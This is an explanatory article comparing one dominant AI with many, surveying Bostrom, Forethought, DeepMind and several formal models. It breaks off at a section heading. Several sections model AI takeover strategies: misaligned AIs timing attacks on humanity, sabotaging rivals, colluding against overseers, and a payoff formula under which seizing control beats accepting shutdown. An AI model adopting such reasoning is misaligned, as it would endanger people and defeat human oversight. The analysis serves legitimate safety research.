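# One dominant AI or many: the models and simulations that compare them, and what they show

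## What is being compared, and what each side claims

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could produce one system, or one controller of such systems, that nobody else can resist. Power could also be spread over several AIs, or a great many, with none able to disable the rest. AI safety researchers disagree about which outcome would be safer for humanity. Those who favour a single dominant system mostly fear that competition would lead rivals to race, neglect safety and perhaps go to war. Supporters of many AIs mostly fear concentrated power, because nobody outside a dominant system could correct its errors.

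Nobody can test a real world with one dominant AI against a real world with many, so part of the debate rests on models. Some are short probability calculations. Others are computer simulations of races between laboratories, or experiments in which AI programs work together and researchers deliberately break some of them. How much each can settle depends on what it compares, and "one AI" and "many AIs" can each mean several quite different situations.

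### Singleton, unipolar and multipolar

Singleton is the broadest of the terms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom borrowed it from set theory, where it means a set with one member. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2006) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can effectively control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

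A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine too strong for anyone to thwart, so it need not involve AI. Two of Bostrom's cases have no ruler. In one, all sufficiently advanced cultures come to hold the same basic values, and the "agency" consists of those values and the people who hold them. In the other, a moral code tells its followers to favour one another, and it spreads until even the holdouts would benefit from joining. A singleton can also contain a great variety of independent agents, as a liberal democracy does. A machine singleton might do little beyond guaranteeing security, and its inhabitants might hardly notice it from day to day. All these singletons can solve global coordination problems, in which parties who each pursue their own interest leave everyone worse off.

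One route to a singleton is a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. The phrase is from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In his earlier note, he writes of a "decisive lead" from a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology, which the leader could use to stop everyone else from catching up. The holder of such an advantage might decline to use it. A singleton can also form without one, by treaty or slow convergence.

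Two further terms describe how power ends up distributed among AIs. In a unipolar outcome, one AI, or whoever controls it, has disabled or outgrown all rivals. In a multipolar outcome, several AIs hold power and none can disable all the others. A unipolar outcome will usually be a singleton, but a singleton need not be unipolar. For example, a world government that firmly controlled hundreds of separately built AIs would be a singleton without a dominant AI.

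The possibilities range from a single AI, to a few, perhaps one for each great power or large company, to millions or billions of AIs of differing design and strength. Many copies of one model are harder to place in this range. They count as many agents and can act in many places at once for different users, but they share training data and any flaws left by training. Researchers call such a population a monoculture, and they call it a correlated failure when several AIs fail together because of a shared cause. A thousand copies of one model may therefore offer little more protection against a hidden flaw than a single copy would.

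### How many AIs, who controls them, and which is likelier

Arguments about one AI or many often confuse the number of AIs with the number of people or organisations that control them. A world with many AIs could still be one in which very few people have most of the power. In *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, an interview with the podcast Cheeky Pint (2026), Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, discussed the company's use of teams of AI agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision. One such team, controlled entirely by OpenAI, worked on a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Altman estimated that this proof alone took about $10 million of computing, according to the edited Chinese transcript, 虎嗅网's *OpenAI创始人奥特曼谈Codex宕机、Token计费争议与多智能体算力竞赛* (2026). He also remarked that if one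 company can spend $10,000 on computing for a contested task and its competitor can spend $100,000, the result is obvious.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own machines, give the opposite combination, in which control is widely spread but the number of distinct designs may be small. Thousands of unconnected people may control copies of the same system. Nearly all the major Chinese AI companies release their models this way, according to *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026).

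Altman prefers a world with a great many AIs. Separately, in an August 2026 interview that Wheatley reports, he warned that a handful of companies or people could end up in control of the technology. He said fear of AI escaping human control could contribute to this, because frightened people will give up liberty for safety. In October he told OpenAI staff about three "endgames" that people in the industry had discussed. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI, Including One Where a Single Firm* first reported the story, and a Chinese summary by 龙, *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路*, gives the details. In the first endgame, an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency enforces safety standards. In the second, the leading laboratories merge or pool their output, much as physicists share the facilities of CERN. In the third, the first company whose AI can improve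 itself uses the resulting wealth to strip every competitor of computing power. Altman leans towards the first and called the third obviously bad.

Each of these plans centralises the rules, the laboratories or the chips, but none determines how many AIs there would be. A trillion agents could operate under an international inspectorate. If that inspectorate could also defeat every challenge to its authority, the arrangement would come close to Bostrom's definition of a singleton.

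Which arrangement is more likely is a separate question from which is better. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points to the long historical trend from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international institutions, and to technologies such as surveillance and reliable lie detection that would make central control easier. But he also says that wider use of cryptography could make some singletons harder to form. He gives no date for his forecast, so a long multipolar period could come first.

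Forecasts for the coming years depend on economics and on how fast a leader could pull ahead. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that development won't inevitably end up in one project. Training costs push towards fewer developers, but if revenues exceed twice the cost of training, two projects can split the market and both cover their costs. Antitrust law is also an obstacle to a monopoly. A single dominant project is harder to rule out if the leader's AI automates AI research and then improves itself so quickly that the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage. Forethought takes that risk seriously and proposes ways to limit it. Regulators could oversee how the leader trains and uses its systems, require it to sell cheap access to models close to its best, and make it sell competitors the weights (the numbers that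 make up a trained model) of models trained with a tenth as much effective computation. These rules would cap the lead only if a government could enforce them against a very powerful company.

### The case for a single agency

Bostrom's argument for a singleton is about coordination. Arms races are expensive even without war, and with new weapons they could end in extinction. He expects a similar problem in space, and cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which competing colonists use up cosmic resources unless a singleton restrains them. He also worries that one state, group or individual might obtain a decisive technology and use it against everyone else. That could produce a singleton too, but one created beforehand by agreement might share the benefits more fairly.

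His last reason is that when many agents compete and evolve over a long period, those that spread fastest come to dominate, and there is no firm reason to expect that anybody will value the traits that help them spread. A singleton could change which traits help agents spread. The argument has some force for a world of many AIs, since software can copy itself and change far more quickly than people can.

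Bostrom argues that a singleton can be good, bad or neutral, and warns that when one goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. In a divided world, other states can overtake a badly run state or intervene in it, its people can leave, better technology can filter in from abroad, and the example of more successful societies can encourage reform. None of these correctives would operate inside a bad singleton, and with good enough surveillance it might last for ever. A good singleton could reduce the danger by deliberately keeping a variety of societies within its borders, but this safeguard depends on the singleton being good in the first place.

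Trying to create a singleton by force while opponents still have real power could bring on the war that the singleton was supposed to prevent. Bostrom adds that trying to stop one from forming may also be dangerous in some situations.

### The case for many

The technologist and science-fiction author Ramez Naam states the opposing view in its most general form. His *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (Naam, 2026) describes a "Singleton" world much narrower than Bostrom's, with one ultra-powerful AI built by people who are both the most trustworthy and the first to succeed. Its safety would depend entirely on flawless design. In Naam's "Plural" world, almost everyone has access to powerful AI, and safety comes from the strength of billions of users, decentralised systems that survive the loss of parts, and widely distributed capabilities that check each other. He expects accidents and malicious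 use in such a world but thinks it worth having despite them. In a later interview, *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) calls concentration of power the greatest risk and argues that defending critical infrastructure requires broad access to AI.

Naam argues from history that over-concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century, while plural societies proved resilient. He says fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments, so the burden of proof lies with those who want a singleton. The record he cites is real, but it concerns humans, whose abilities differ within narrow limits and whose rulers have always needed many other people to cooperate. The idea that AIs would restrain each other in the same way is also largely a hypothesis so far. Rod Deyo, a reader, replied under the essay that a plural future is more likely but not particularly comforting,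 because a world with a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons would not be safe.

Altman's preference is close to Naam's. In the Cheeky Pint interview, quoted by the newsletter author Parekh (2026) in *AI*, he said he "would much rather intuitively have a trillion AIs", each a little more intelligent than a human, take their place in society than a single AI of immense intelligence. His reason, in Parekh's paraphrase, is that society is remarkably robust for all its faults, because many people collaborate and keep each other in check. He describes the preference as intuitive and offers no model or data for the safety claim. Altman had worried that AI would tend towards one centralised mind, and now thinks teams of agents are the more promising direction. When his interviewer, the Stripe co-founder John Collison, asked whether different models could have competing incentives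 to watch each other, Altman called this promising and, in 虎嗅网's transcript, said he guessed that teams of agents would have different safety properties from single agents.

Altman does not treat having many AIs as a substitute for alignment. An aligned AI is one whose goals are compatible with human interests, though each model in this debate has its own test for compatibility. Altman told Collison that a sandbox, a sealed environment for running an AI, works up to a point and that monitoring works somewhat further. Beyond that, he said, people need confidence that the system's goals include keeping humans in control of the future.

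Other advocates of multipolar futures describe more exactly how AIs might check each other. If two AIs, each too strong for humans to defeat, came into conflict, humans might still decide the outcome by siding with the better one, which they could not do if there were only one AI. AIs with unrelated origins may also make better overseers, because they seem less likely to collude in deceiving the people who consult them. Both arguments depend on the AIs being different from each other and close enough in strength for a small contribution to matter.

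### General intelligence as a network

The arguments so far assume that somebody could choose between one AI and many. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind think the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any task humans routinely perform, might arrive as a network without anyone having chosen it. *Distributional AGI Safety* calls this the patchwork AGI hypothesis. In this scenario, agents that each fall short of general intelligence pass tasks to one another and can together do things that none of them could do alone.

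Tomašev and colleagues give the example of agents producing a financial report. One agent coordinates and asks a second to search for market news and company filings. A third extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse the trends. The coordinator then assembles the report. Standard communication protocols let agents from different developers form such groups. Tomašev and colleagues think the network might not even need a coordinator, since agents could find each other's skills and pay for them.

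Part of the argument relies on the weaknesses of single models in 2025, when most could complete only software tasks that took a person under three hours. Later models can complete much longer tasks. The economic part of the argument is less dated. A model that can do everything costs more than most jobs justify, so there will be demand for cheaper, more specialised agents even if the best model could do all the work.

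Under this hypothesis, the safety problem lies in the group rather than in a single AI. Developers can test one model before they release it, but a patchwork AGI might have no clear moment of arrival. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve tasks, across many fields, that none of their members can solve alone. The group could also do harm that nobody would predict from its members, for instance through collusion. Tomašev and colleagues note that agents may be copies of one base model, which would reduce conflict of aims within the group. That is an advantage if the shared aims are good, but if they are bad, it removes the disagreement that advocates of many AIs rely on.

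The safeguards that Tomašev and colleagues propose also make the two camps harder to separate. They want markets for agents, insulated from the outside world, with reputation systems, insurance and limits on how much power any agent or group can accumulate. Some central body would have to enforce these safeguards, and they acknowledge that powerful humans, or the patchwork AGI itself, could capture that body and use it as a weapon. A multipolar world may therefore need a central body strong enough to keep it multipolar, and the whole arrangement could fail if that body does.

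### One project or several

Forethought considers the more practical question of whether western governments should merge their AGI development into a single project. This question is about the number of developers, and one developer might well run many AIs. The analysis covers the trade-off in more detail than the other texts here, though Forethought calls it a rough research note.

A merger would remove competition between western companies, but its effect on the race with China is uncertain. Pooled computing power might lengthen the American lead and leave more time for a pause at the critical stage, but China might respond with a merger of its own, and bureaucracy might slow the single project. Competition can also help safety, because companies have reason to examine their rivals' systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

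It is equally unclear whether one project or several would be more secure. A single project would give attackers fewer separate systems to target and could draw on government protection. But it would also be a far more tempting target, and if it grew large enough, it might have more people and buildings for attackers to exploit than several small projects combined.

Forethought finds the effect on power much easier to predict. A single project would have more resources, face fewer outsiders with the expertise to expose wrongdoing, and lack the commercial incentive to sell its best systems to everyone else. Insiders could more easily give the AI a secret loyalty, and so more easily stage a coup. A well-designed project could include checks and balances, but these would be a matter of policy, and the project might ignore them once it was powerful enough.

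Forethought's best guess is that centralisation is "probably net bad", with great uncertainty. The estimate depends on how likely an AI takeover is. Its authors put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below ten per cent, lower than many of their colleagues do, and have not modelled the trade-off numerically. Someone who thought takeover was much more likely, and that centralisation would reduce the risk, could accept the rest of the analysis and reach the opposite conclusion. Forethought also holds that getting a good version of either arrangement matters more than which one is chosen. If that is right, a model that varies only the number of AIs or developers will leave out much of what decides the outcome.

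### The trade-offs

Most of these disagreements come down to six claims, three on each side. Each claim describes something that could happen, but the two sides disagree about how often it would happen and how much it would matter.

| Claimed advantage | Why it might hold | The other side's reply |
|---|---|---|
| **One AI:** no race | With no rival close behind, a developer can slow down when safety requires it. | The race may carry on between countries, or grow fiercer as others try to catch up. Competition can also reward safety work (Forethought). |
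| **One AI:** no war between AIs | A single top agency has no equal to fight. | Opponents with real power may resist its creation, and the attempt may start the war (Bostrom). |
| **One AI:** fewer actors able to cause a catastrophe | Each additional owner of a dangerous capability is another person who might misuse it or lose control of it. | Broad access strengthens defenders as well as attackers (Naam). A single project attracts more serious attacks (Forethought). |
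| **Many AIs:** no single point of failure | If one fails, the others keep working. | Copies of one model can all fail from the same cause. More AIs also means more chances that one of them is dangerous. |
| **Many AIs:** checks on any one AI | Rivals can expose, outbid or jointly resist an AI that misbehaves. | AIs may collude, or one group may gain enough power to resist control (Tomašev and colleagues). |
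| **Many AIs:** a chance to correct mistakes | Better-run societies survive, and the others can copy them or lose people to them. | Some mistakes leave nobody to learn from them. Competition may also favour harmful traits, which a good singleton could restrain (Bostrom). |

The third and fourth rows describe opposing effects. Adding more AIs makes it more likely that at least one is good, but also that at least one is bad. Which effect matters more depends on whether one bad AI is enough to cause a catastrophe or one good AI is enough to prevent it, and on how independently the AIs fail.

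### What the models vary

Several kinds of model address parts of this dispute. The simplest are probability models, which vary the number of AIs, the chance that each is aligned, and how correlated their failures are. One example is a thought experiment that gives every AI the same ten-per-cent chance of being aligned. These are toy models, kept simple to isolate one mechanism, and are of no use as forecasts.

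Researchers use timing and conflict models to study whether a leader could disable its rivals before they grow strong enough to resist. The settings include the size of the head start, the speed of growth and how much the attacker loses by attacking. The models can also vary what the leader knows. An agent is known if the others have observed it and hidden otherwise. With an open roster, no agent can be sure that its list of the others is complete, so even an AI that has beaten every rival it can see has to consider that there may be more.

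In simulated races, laboratories or states choose between speed and safety, and the modeller varies the number of competitors, the gap between them, or what each knows about the others. Some simulations represent the race with equations, while others have people or language models act as the competitors.

Experiments with teams of AI agents use working systems. A centralised team has one coordinator that directs or checks the members, while the members of a distributed team deal with each other directly. Researchers can change the team's structure, make some members faulty, and build the team from one model or several. Part of the case for diverse teams comes from these experiments. Simulated societies are larger, and they are computer models known as agent-based simulations, in which many agents follow rules or run on language models. Researchers can change the population, the institutions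 or the model behind the agents, and observe the overall outcome.

No published simulation appears to put both a singleton and a multipolar world through the same failures, though a small one may have gone unnoticed in a forum post or a grant-funded project. The closest are comparisons between centralised and distributed teams, but the coordinator of a dozen agents cannot prevent rivals from emerging, so it is a poor stand-in for a singleton. Evidence on whether one dominant AI is better than many therefore has to come from models that each cover part of the question, under assumptions that do not always match.

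A direct comparison of a singleton and a multipolar world would have to give both the same total computing power, the same chance that any newly trained model is misaligned, and the same schedule of faults and attacks, while changing only the number of AIs and the number of controllers. It would also have to let one kind of world turn into the other, since a multipolar world that usually ends in conquest by its strongest member is not a stable alternative to a singleton. Its designers would have to decide in advance how to score the results, because a singleton that prevents many small disasters but very occasionally causes a final one could do better on average yearly harm and worse on the chance of survival.

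## Does safety rise with the number of AIs?

The simplest models treat each AI's alignment as a matter of chance. In a short thought experiment, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that every new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned with humanity. In a unipolar outcome, the one dominant superintelligence therefore has a 10% chance of being aligned. In a multipolar outcome with a very large population of superintelligences, about a tenth of them will almost certainly be aligned, by the law of large numbers.

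Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer a world with many AIs. The tenth of the AIs that are aligned would act as humanity's advocates, and a critical mass of them might be enough for humanity to survive even if most of the others were hostile. Humans might also keep some influence by joining a coalition of AIs, as small states do in international politics. The main danger is a long war between AIs, in which humanity could become a "civilian casualty". Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that gambling on one AI could be safer if such wars were likely enough.

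The thought experiment specifies what share of the AIs are aligned, but not what those AIs can achieve. If a tenth of the AIs are aligned, they might protect everybody, or the other nine tenths might quickly destroy them.

### Ten AIs under three rules

The chance of a safe outcome depends heavily on how many aligned AIs humanity needs. Suppose there are ten equally strong AIs, and each is aligned with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least k of them are aligned is the sum of C(10, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(10 − i) for i from k to 10, where C(10, i) is the number of ways to choose i AIs out of ten. The table compares one AI with ten under three such requirements.

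| Chance that each AI is aligned | One AI | Ten AIs, one aligned is enough | Ten AIs, at least six must be aligned | Ten AIs, all must be aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 0.015% | one in ten billion |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 38% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 90% | almost 100% | 99.8% | 35% |

Ten AIs are always safer than one if a single aligned AI is enough, and always less safe if all ten must be aligned. If a majority must be aligned, ten are safer only when p, each AI's chance of being aligned, is above roughly 58%.

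The case for many AIs is more fragile than the 65% figure suggests, because it depends on how many aligned AIs are needed to keep humanity safe. If each AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, ten AIs give humanity a 26% chance when two aligned AIs are enough, but only 7% when three are needed, which is worse than the single AI's 10%. Among a hundred AIs, the probability of at least five aligned ones is about 98%, and the probability of at least twenty is about 0.2%. In a very large population, humanity is almost certainly safe if the critical mass is below a tenth of the AIs and almost certainly unsafe if it is above. The thought experiment therefore supports a multipolar world only if the critical mass is that small.

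When every AI must be aligned, developers have to meet a higher standard for each one as the number grows. To keep a 90% chance that all of them are aligned, each of ten AIs would need about a 99% chance of being aligned, and each of a thousand would need about 99.99%.

All these figures assume independent draws. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that many agents will probably run on a few similar models, which makes that assumption doubtful.

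### Which rule fits the world

One aligned AI among ten could be enough if defence had such a large advantage over attack that one defender could shield humanity from nine hostile systems. It could also be enough if the other nine wanted things that humans can spare and kept their bargains. In both cases, the aligned AI must survive long enough to help.

The majority rule suits a world in which AIs take sides and combine their strength. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an essay on what a world of many AIs might look like, compares misaligned AIs with the criminals in a human society. If defence is stronger than attack, or about equal to it, a high enough proportion of aligned AIs can contain a rogue and shut it down. Six out of ten is only an illustrative threshold. Hostile AIs may distrust each other as much as they distrust humans, in which case three cooperating aligned AIs might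 be the largest bloc. Alignment might also make an AI slightly less capable, in which case six aligned AIs could lose to four misaligned ones.

If offence has a large advantage, all ten AIs must be aligned, because one misaligned AI can do immense damage whatever the others do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that offence currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. The question is open in computer security, where *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collects nine arguments favouring defence and nine favouring offence, without trying to decide between them.

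Different rules could therefore hold for different weapons. A population of mostly aligned AIs might easily stop a rogue AI that attacks computer networks but fail to stop one that releases a pathogen. Survival depends most on the strictest rule that applies to any weapon an AI could obtain.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein rely on coalitions between humans and AIs when they argue that many AIs are safer, but their timing model assumes that AIs fight instead of bargaining. They defend that assumption by arguing that rivals have private information, reasons to misrepresent it, and no way to bind themselves to a deal. The same obstacles would hinder deals between AIs and humans. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that these obstacles are especially likely in that case, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret. Humans could still be useful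 partners to an AI that needed their power stations or factories, but their influence would probably fade as that need did.

### The unilateralist's curse

Adding more agents can make a harmful action more likely even when all of them mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider agents who all care only about the common good. Any of them can carry out some initiative alone, and each acts on its own estimate of the initiative's value, which contains random error. If the initiative is harmful, the agent with the highest estimate may still go ahead, and the larger the group, the more that agent is likely to have overestimated the value.

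If each of n agents has an independent chance p of mistaking a harmful initiative for a good one, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 1%, that chance is about 10% for ten agents and 63% for a hundred. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, the initiative's true value is −1, and the agents' errors in estimating it follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each agent then has about a 16% chance of judging the initiative to be good, and with only four agents the chance that at least one acts is about 50%. In one of their hypothetical cases, twenty countries could each cool the planet by spraying aerosols, and the planet cools because one country sprays after the other nineteen decide against it.

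The formula reverses the "all must be aligned" rule, with p as the chance of a disastrous mistake, so it applies to a world where every AI is aligned but some have poor judgment. Bostrom and colleagues call the curse the obverse of Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that the average estimate of a large group tends to be accurate if its members are more often right than wrong and their errors are uncorrelated. A hundred AIs could be much safer than one if they vote, but much more dangerous if they act separately.

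The curse also works in reverse when any one agent can block an initiative that needs everyone's cooperation, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can with its veto. In a world of many AIs, a single refusal could likewise break an agreement to pause some dangerous line of research.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Agents can pool their information or hold a majority vote. If they cannot communicate, each can demand stronger evidence before acting. In their example, a lone agent should act whenever its estimate is above zero, but the best cut-off rises to 0.54 for two agents and to 1 for four. An agent usually has to know roughly how many others there are to set the right cut-off, which would be difficult if agents could join or leave at any time.

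*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, stresses that such corrections are possible and treats it as a misconception that the curse afflicts even rational agents who allow for it. Another reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, disputes that unilateral action does harm on the whole. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a similar objection from history, using the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against it. They answer that people may remember the successes of mavericks better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse was a useful corrective. Neither answer would help much if a single failure could be irreversible.

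A singleton that makes a hundred separate decisions, each with a 1% chance of disaster, also has a 63% chance of at least one disaster. It avoids only the extra risk that comes from several agents facing the same decision. The singleton could learn from its early mistakes, but so could a group of AIs that shared what they learned.

### How many people should hold power

In the models so far, every AI is either aligned or not. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* has more than two types, and it counts people who hold power after an intelligence explosion (a period of very rapid, AI-driven progress) instead of AIs. It uses a model to find how many powerholders would give the best chance of a future close to the best possible one.

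The model starts with three types of agent. "Bodhisattvas" have the correct values, whatever those turn out to be, and want to use distant galaxies to realise them. "Rivals" want the same galaxies for an incompatible purpose. "Easygoers", by far the most common type, care mainly about a pleasant life in the Milky Way. After an auction of space, easygoers own the nearby resources, while bodhisattvas and rivals split the cheap distant ones. With B bodhisattvas and R rivals, the future achieves B/(B + R) of its potential value.

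If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival, the expected value under a single ruler is 0.01%, because the ruler is almost certainly an easygoer. It rises to about 9% with a thousand powerholders and 43% with ten thousand, then levels off at 50%. Adding people raises the expected value only until the group is likely to include someone who cares about the distant galaxies. After that, adding more makes the outcome more predictable but no better on average.

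Forethought then adds "destroyers", any one of whom reduces the total value to zero. If one person in 100,000 is a destroyer and the other rates are unchanged, the expected value peaks at about 40% with around 15,000 powerholders, then falls to 18% with 100,000 and almost nothing with a million. The model therefore combines two of the rules above, since one good actor is enough to create most of the value and one bad actor is enough to destroy it. Forethought guesses that between one in ten thousand and one in a hundred million people are destroyers, which puts the best number of powerholders at about ten thousand. It also thinks one person is rather unlikely to be able to destroy so much, because the others would probably see the danger and demand safeguards.

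Larger groups can also gain more from deals. If everyone values a shared good at a thousandth of what they value their own private projects, nobody would fund it alone, but a thousand people would all gain from a binding agreement to do so. In general, the group needs at least 1/m members, where m is the value of the shared good relative to the private one. Forethought guesses that m is between one in a million and one, so larger groups keep helping up to about a million people. Powerholders may also reflect better on their values if equals challenge them, and most of that gain comes from the first ten to a hundred people. Overall, Forethought estimates that the best number of powerholders is between ten thousand and a million. It suspects the true figure is higher because the model leaves out fairness and the kind of person who seizes power.

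The answer depends heavily on the auction being peaceful and the winners keeping what they bought. If more than a tenth of powerholders were rivals, a few bodhisattvas would achieve little without a wider deal. The model also assumes that powerholders differ as much as randomly chosen living people, but ten thousand members of one ruling party would be more alike. Applying the model to AIs requires a further assumption, because nobody knows how common each type would be among them. The range does suggest that going from one powerholder to a few thousand matters far more than going from a million to a billion.

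*Game of AGI*, an earlier program, also concerns who holds power. The user guesses inputs such as the number of organisations that will develop AGI, the number of people in each, and the chance that a member of a corrupt organisation turns whistleblower. The program then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing a million random samples around these guesses to calculate a probability of existential catastrophe. More organisations tend to lower this probability, but that follows from the assumptions that a single controller is almost certainly corrupt and that corruption counts as catastrophe. The program leaves out destructive "bad apples" and wars between AIs, two of the main reasons to fear large numbers of AIs, and it treats its inputs as independent.

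### Waiting or striking early

The number of AIs may also change how each one behaves. In a toy model of slow takeover, every AI is a maximiser whose goal is incompatible with all the others, so each threatens both humans and its rivals. An AI that waits gets better at defeating humanity, but new rivals keep appearing. Its chance of final success is P(t)/N(t), where P(t) is the probability that it could defeat humanity at time t and N(t) is the effective number of AIs that would then fight for control.

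Suppose P starts at 1% and doubles every year, while N starts at one and grows by half every year. The AI's best strategy is to wait between six and seven years, until it is certain to defeat humanity, and then strike at once. By then its chance of final success is about 7%. If the two growth rates are swapped, that chance falls from the first day, so the AI should attack immediately, with a 1% chance of success. This makes the weaker and slower-growing AIs the most reckless. Humanity would see a series of failed attacks and might use these warnings to improve its defences. This helps only if humanity survives the failed attacks, and it might not survive one that used an engineered disease.

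An AI could also sabotage the development of new rivals, or stage a moderately destructive attack by a competitor to frighten humans into slowing AI down. Several AIs could pool their knowledge until they were sure of defeating humanity, which is probably the worst case, but their pact would be unstable if striking first brought even a small advantage. In the model's example, a prisoner's dilemma, two AIs get 50 points each if both wait. If only one attacks, it gets 51 and the other gets 10. If both attack, each gets 20. In a more hopeful version, defeating humanity would also give the winner power over every other AI, so the others have reason to help humans against the leading AI.

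The results depend on the assumption that the AIs cannot make peace. Two AIs with different goals might agree to pursue a mixture of both, weighted by their strength, if each could verify that the other would comply. That would prevent war between them, but humans would benefit only if the mixture included their interests. The size of the prize also matters. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a similar pressure on human developers, who may rush to deploy AI even when they expect to end up worse off, because the winner takes everything. Sharing enough of the prize with the losers removes the pressure. Rival AIs might likewise be more patient if losing did not mean destruction.

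*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) calculates when a single AI has an incentive to seize control from humans who may switch it off. The AI earns a reward r at every step, discounts future rewards by a factor γ per step, and faces a probability p of shutdown at each step. Continued cooperation is worth r/(1 − γ(1 − p)). Seizing control is worth γr/(1 − γ) − C, where C is a one-time penalty. With γ at 0.99 and p at 1%, cooperation is worth about 50r and control 99r − C, so a takeover is worth more than cooperation unless C exceeds about 49 steps' reward.

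Saklakov leaves the case of several AIs open, but a rival that might destroy the AI would enter the formula just as a human with an off-switch does. If rivals raised the total risk to 5% per step, cooperation would be worth only about 17r, and the AI would do better by taking over whenever the penalty for doing so was below 82r. This result depends on the model's assumption that takeovers always succeed. Rivals would also make a takeover less likely to succeed, and whether they deter an AI or provoke it depends on whether this effect outweighs the added risk of cooperating.

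### When the aligned share changes

A fixed chance of alignment, p, is the least realistic part of these models. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* argues that the main advantage of many AIs is that developers get several attempts. They can study the faults of early systems and correct them in later ones, so p should rise over time, whereas a singleton has to be right the first time. The essay also cites Bostrom's worry that competition favours the agents that spread fastest, which could lower p. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that a more varied population might be harder to align, because one method would not work on every design. They also argue that more AGI projects make it harder for humanity to decide not to build AGI at all.

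*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models competition between aligned and self-directed copies of an AI. Aligned copies spend some of their resources on serving humans, while self-directed copies spend all of theirs on replicating, which gives them an advantage. But copies from one lineage tend to fail together, and humans then choose which ones to restore. If humans favour the copies that served them, alignment acts as insurance against these failures, and natural selection can preserve a mixture of both behaviours.

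The insurance loses its value if humans often restore the wrong copies, or if AIs learn to restore themselves. Humans may also stop trying to tell the right copies from the wrong ones, since everybody shares the benefit whether or not they helped. Lo and Zhao find that even when some alignment survives, it may be too little to keep the human population from declining. When AIs can grow without human help, a shrinking human population has less to offer them, which further weakens the incentive for alignment. AIs that cannot restore themselves decline along with the humans they depend on, and under the model's assumptions this prevents them from driving humanity to extinction.

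## Can the first AI eliminate its rivals?

A population of AIs can restrain its members only if it forms. The first powerful AI might disable every rival before any could resist, whatever its developers had planned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who tentatively prefer a world with many AIs, built the Lag-Attack-Defense model to work out when this would happen.

The model comes from *The Polarity Problem*, a draft they wrote in 2023 during a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and posted online for comments. They do not seem to have revised it or published it in a journal. The Center's profile page for Simon Goldstein lists it without a journal, but marks another paper by the same pair as published. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein 2025), later published in *AI & Society*, uses a model of bargaining instead of timing.

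### Four lengths of time

The model has four quantities, all of them durations:

- **Takeoff time (T)** runs from the moment an AI comes into existence until it is pursuing its goals autonomously and is able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence. It may not yet be superintelligent by then.
- **Lag time (L)** is the gap between the start of the first AI's takeoff and the start of the second's.
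- **Attack time (A)** is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack, meaning any action that permanently disempowers a rival with no completed defence.
- **Defence time (D)** is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and complete a defence.

If time is measured from the start of the first AI's takeoff, that AI can strike at T + A. The second AI starts L later, so its defence is ready at L + T + D. The outcome is unipolar if the attack comes first, which means T + A < L + T + D. The takeoff time T appears on both sides and cancels, leaving A < L + D.

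Suppose takeoff lasts 100 days, the second AI lags the first by 20 days, an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 5. The first AI can strike on day 130, but the second is safe from day 125, so both survive. If takeoff lasts only 10 days, the dates become 40 and 35, and both still survive. The second AI survives only if the lag plus the time it needs to prepare a defence is shorter than the time the first needs to prepare an attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore describe the model as biased towards offence.

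Takeoff time cancels only because the model assumes it is the same for both AIs. If the times differ, the condition becomes A < L + D + (T₂ − T₁), where T₁ and T₂ are the takeoff times of the first and second AIs. A second AI that took off in 60 days instead of 100 would more than make up for a 20-day lag. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that takeoff times could differ, for instance if aligning an AI makes it slightly less capable, but use one value for simplicity.

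The simplest version makes seven assumptions besides the ban on bargaining. There are only two AIs, and each knows which of them is ahead. The first AI always attacks and the second always defends, and both act as soon as they can. An attack succeeds if and only if the target has not finished its defence. There is one round of action, and neither AI knows what the other has chosen to do.

### From durations to probabilities

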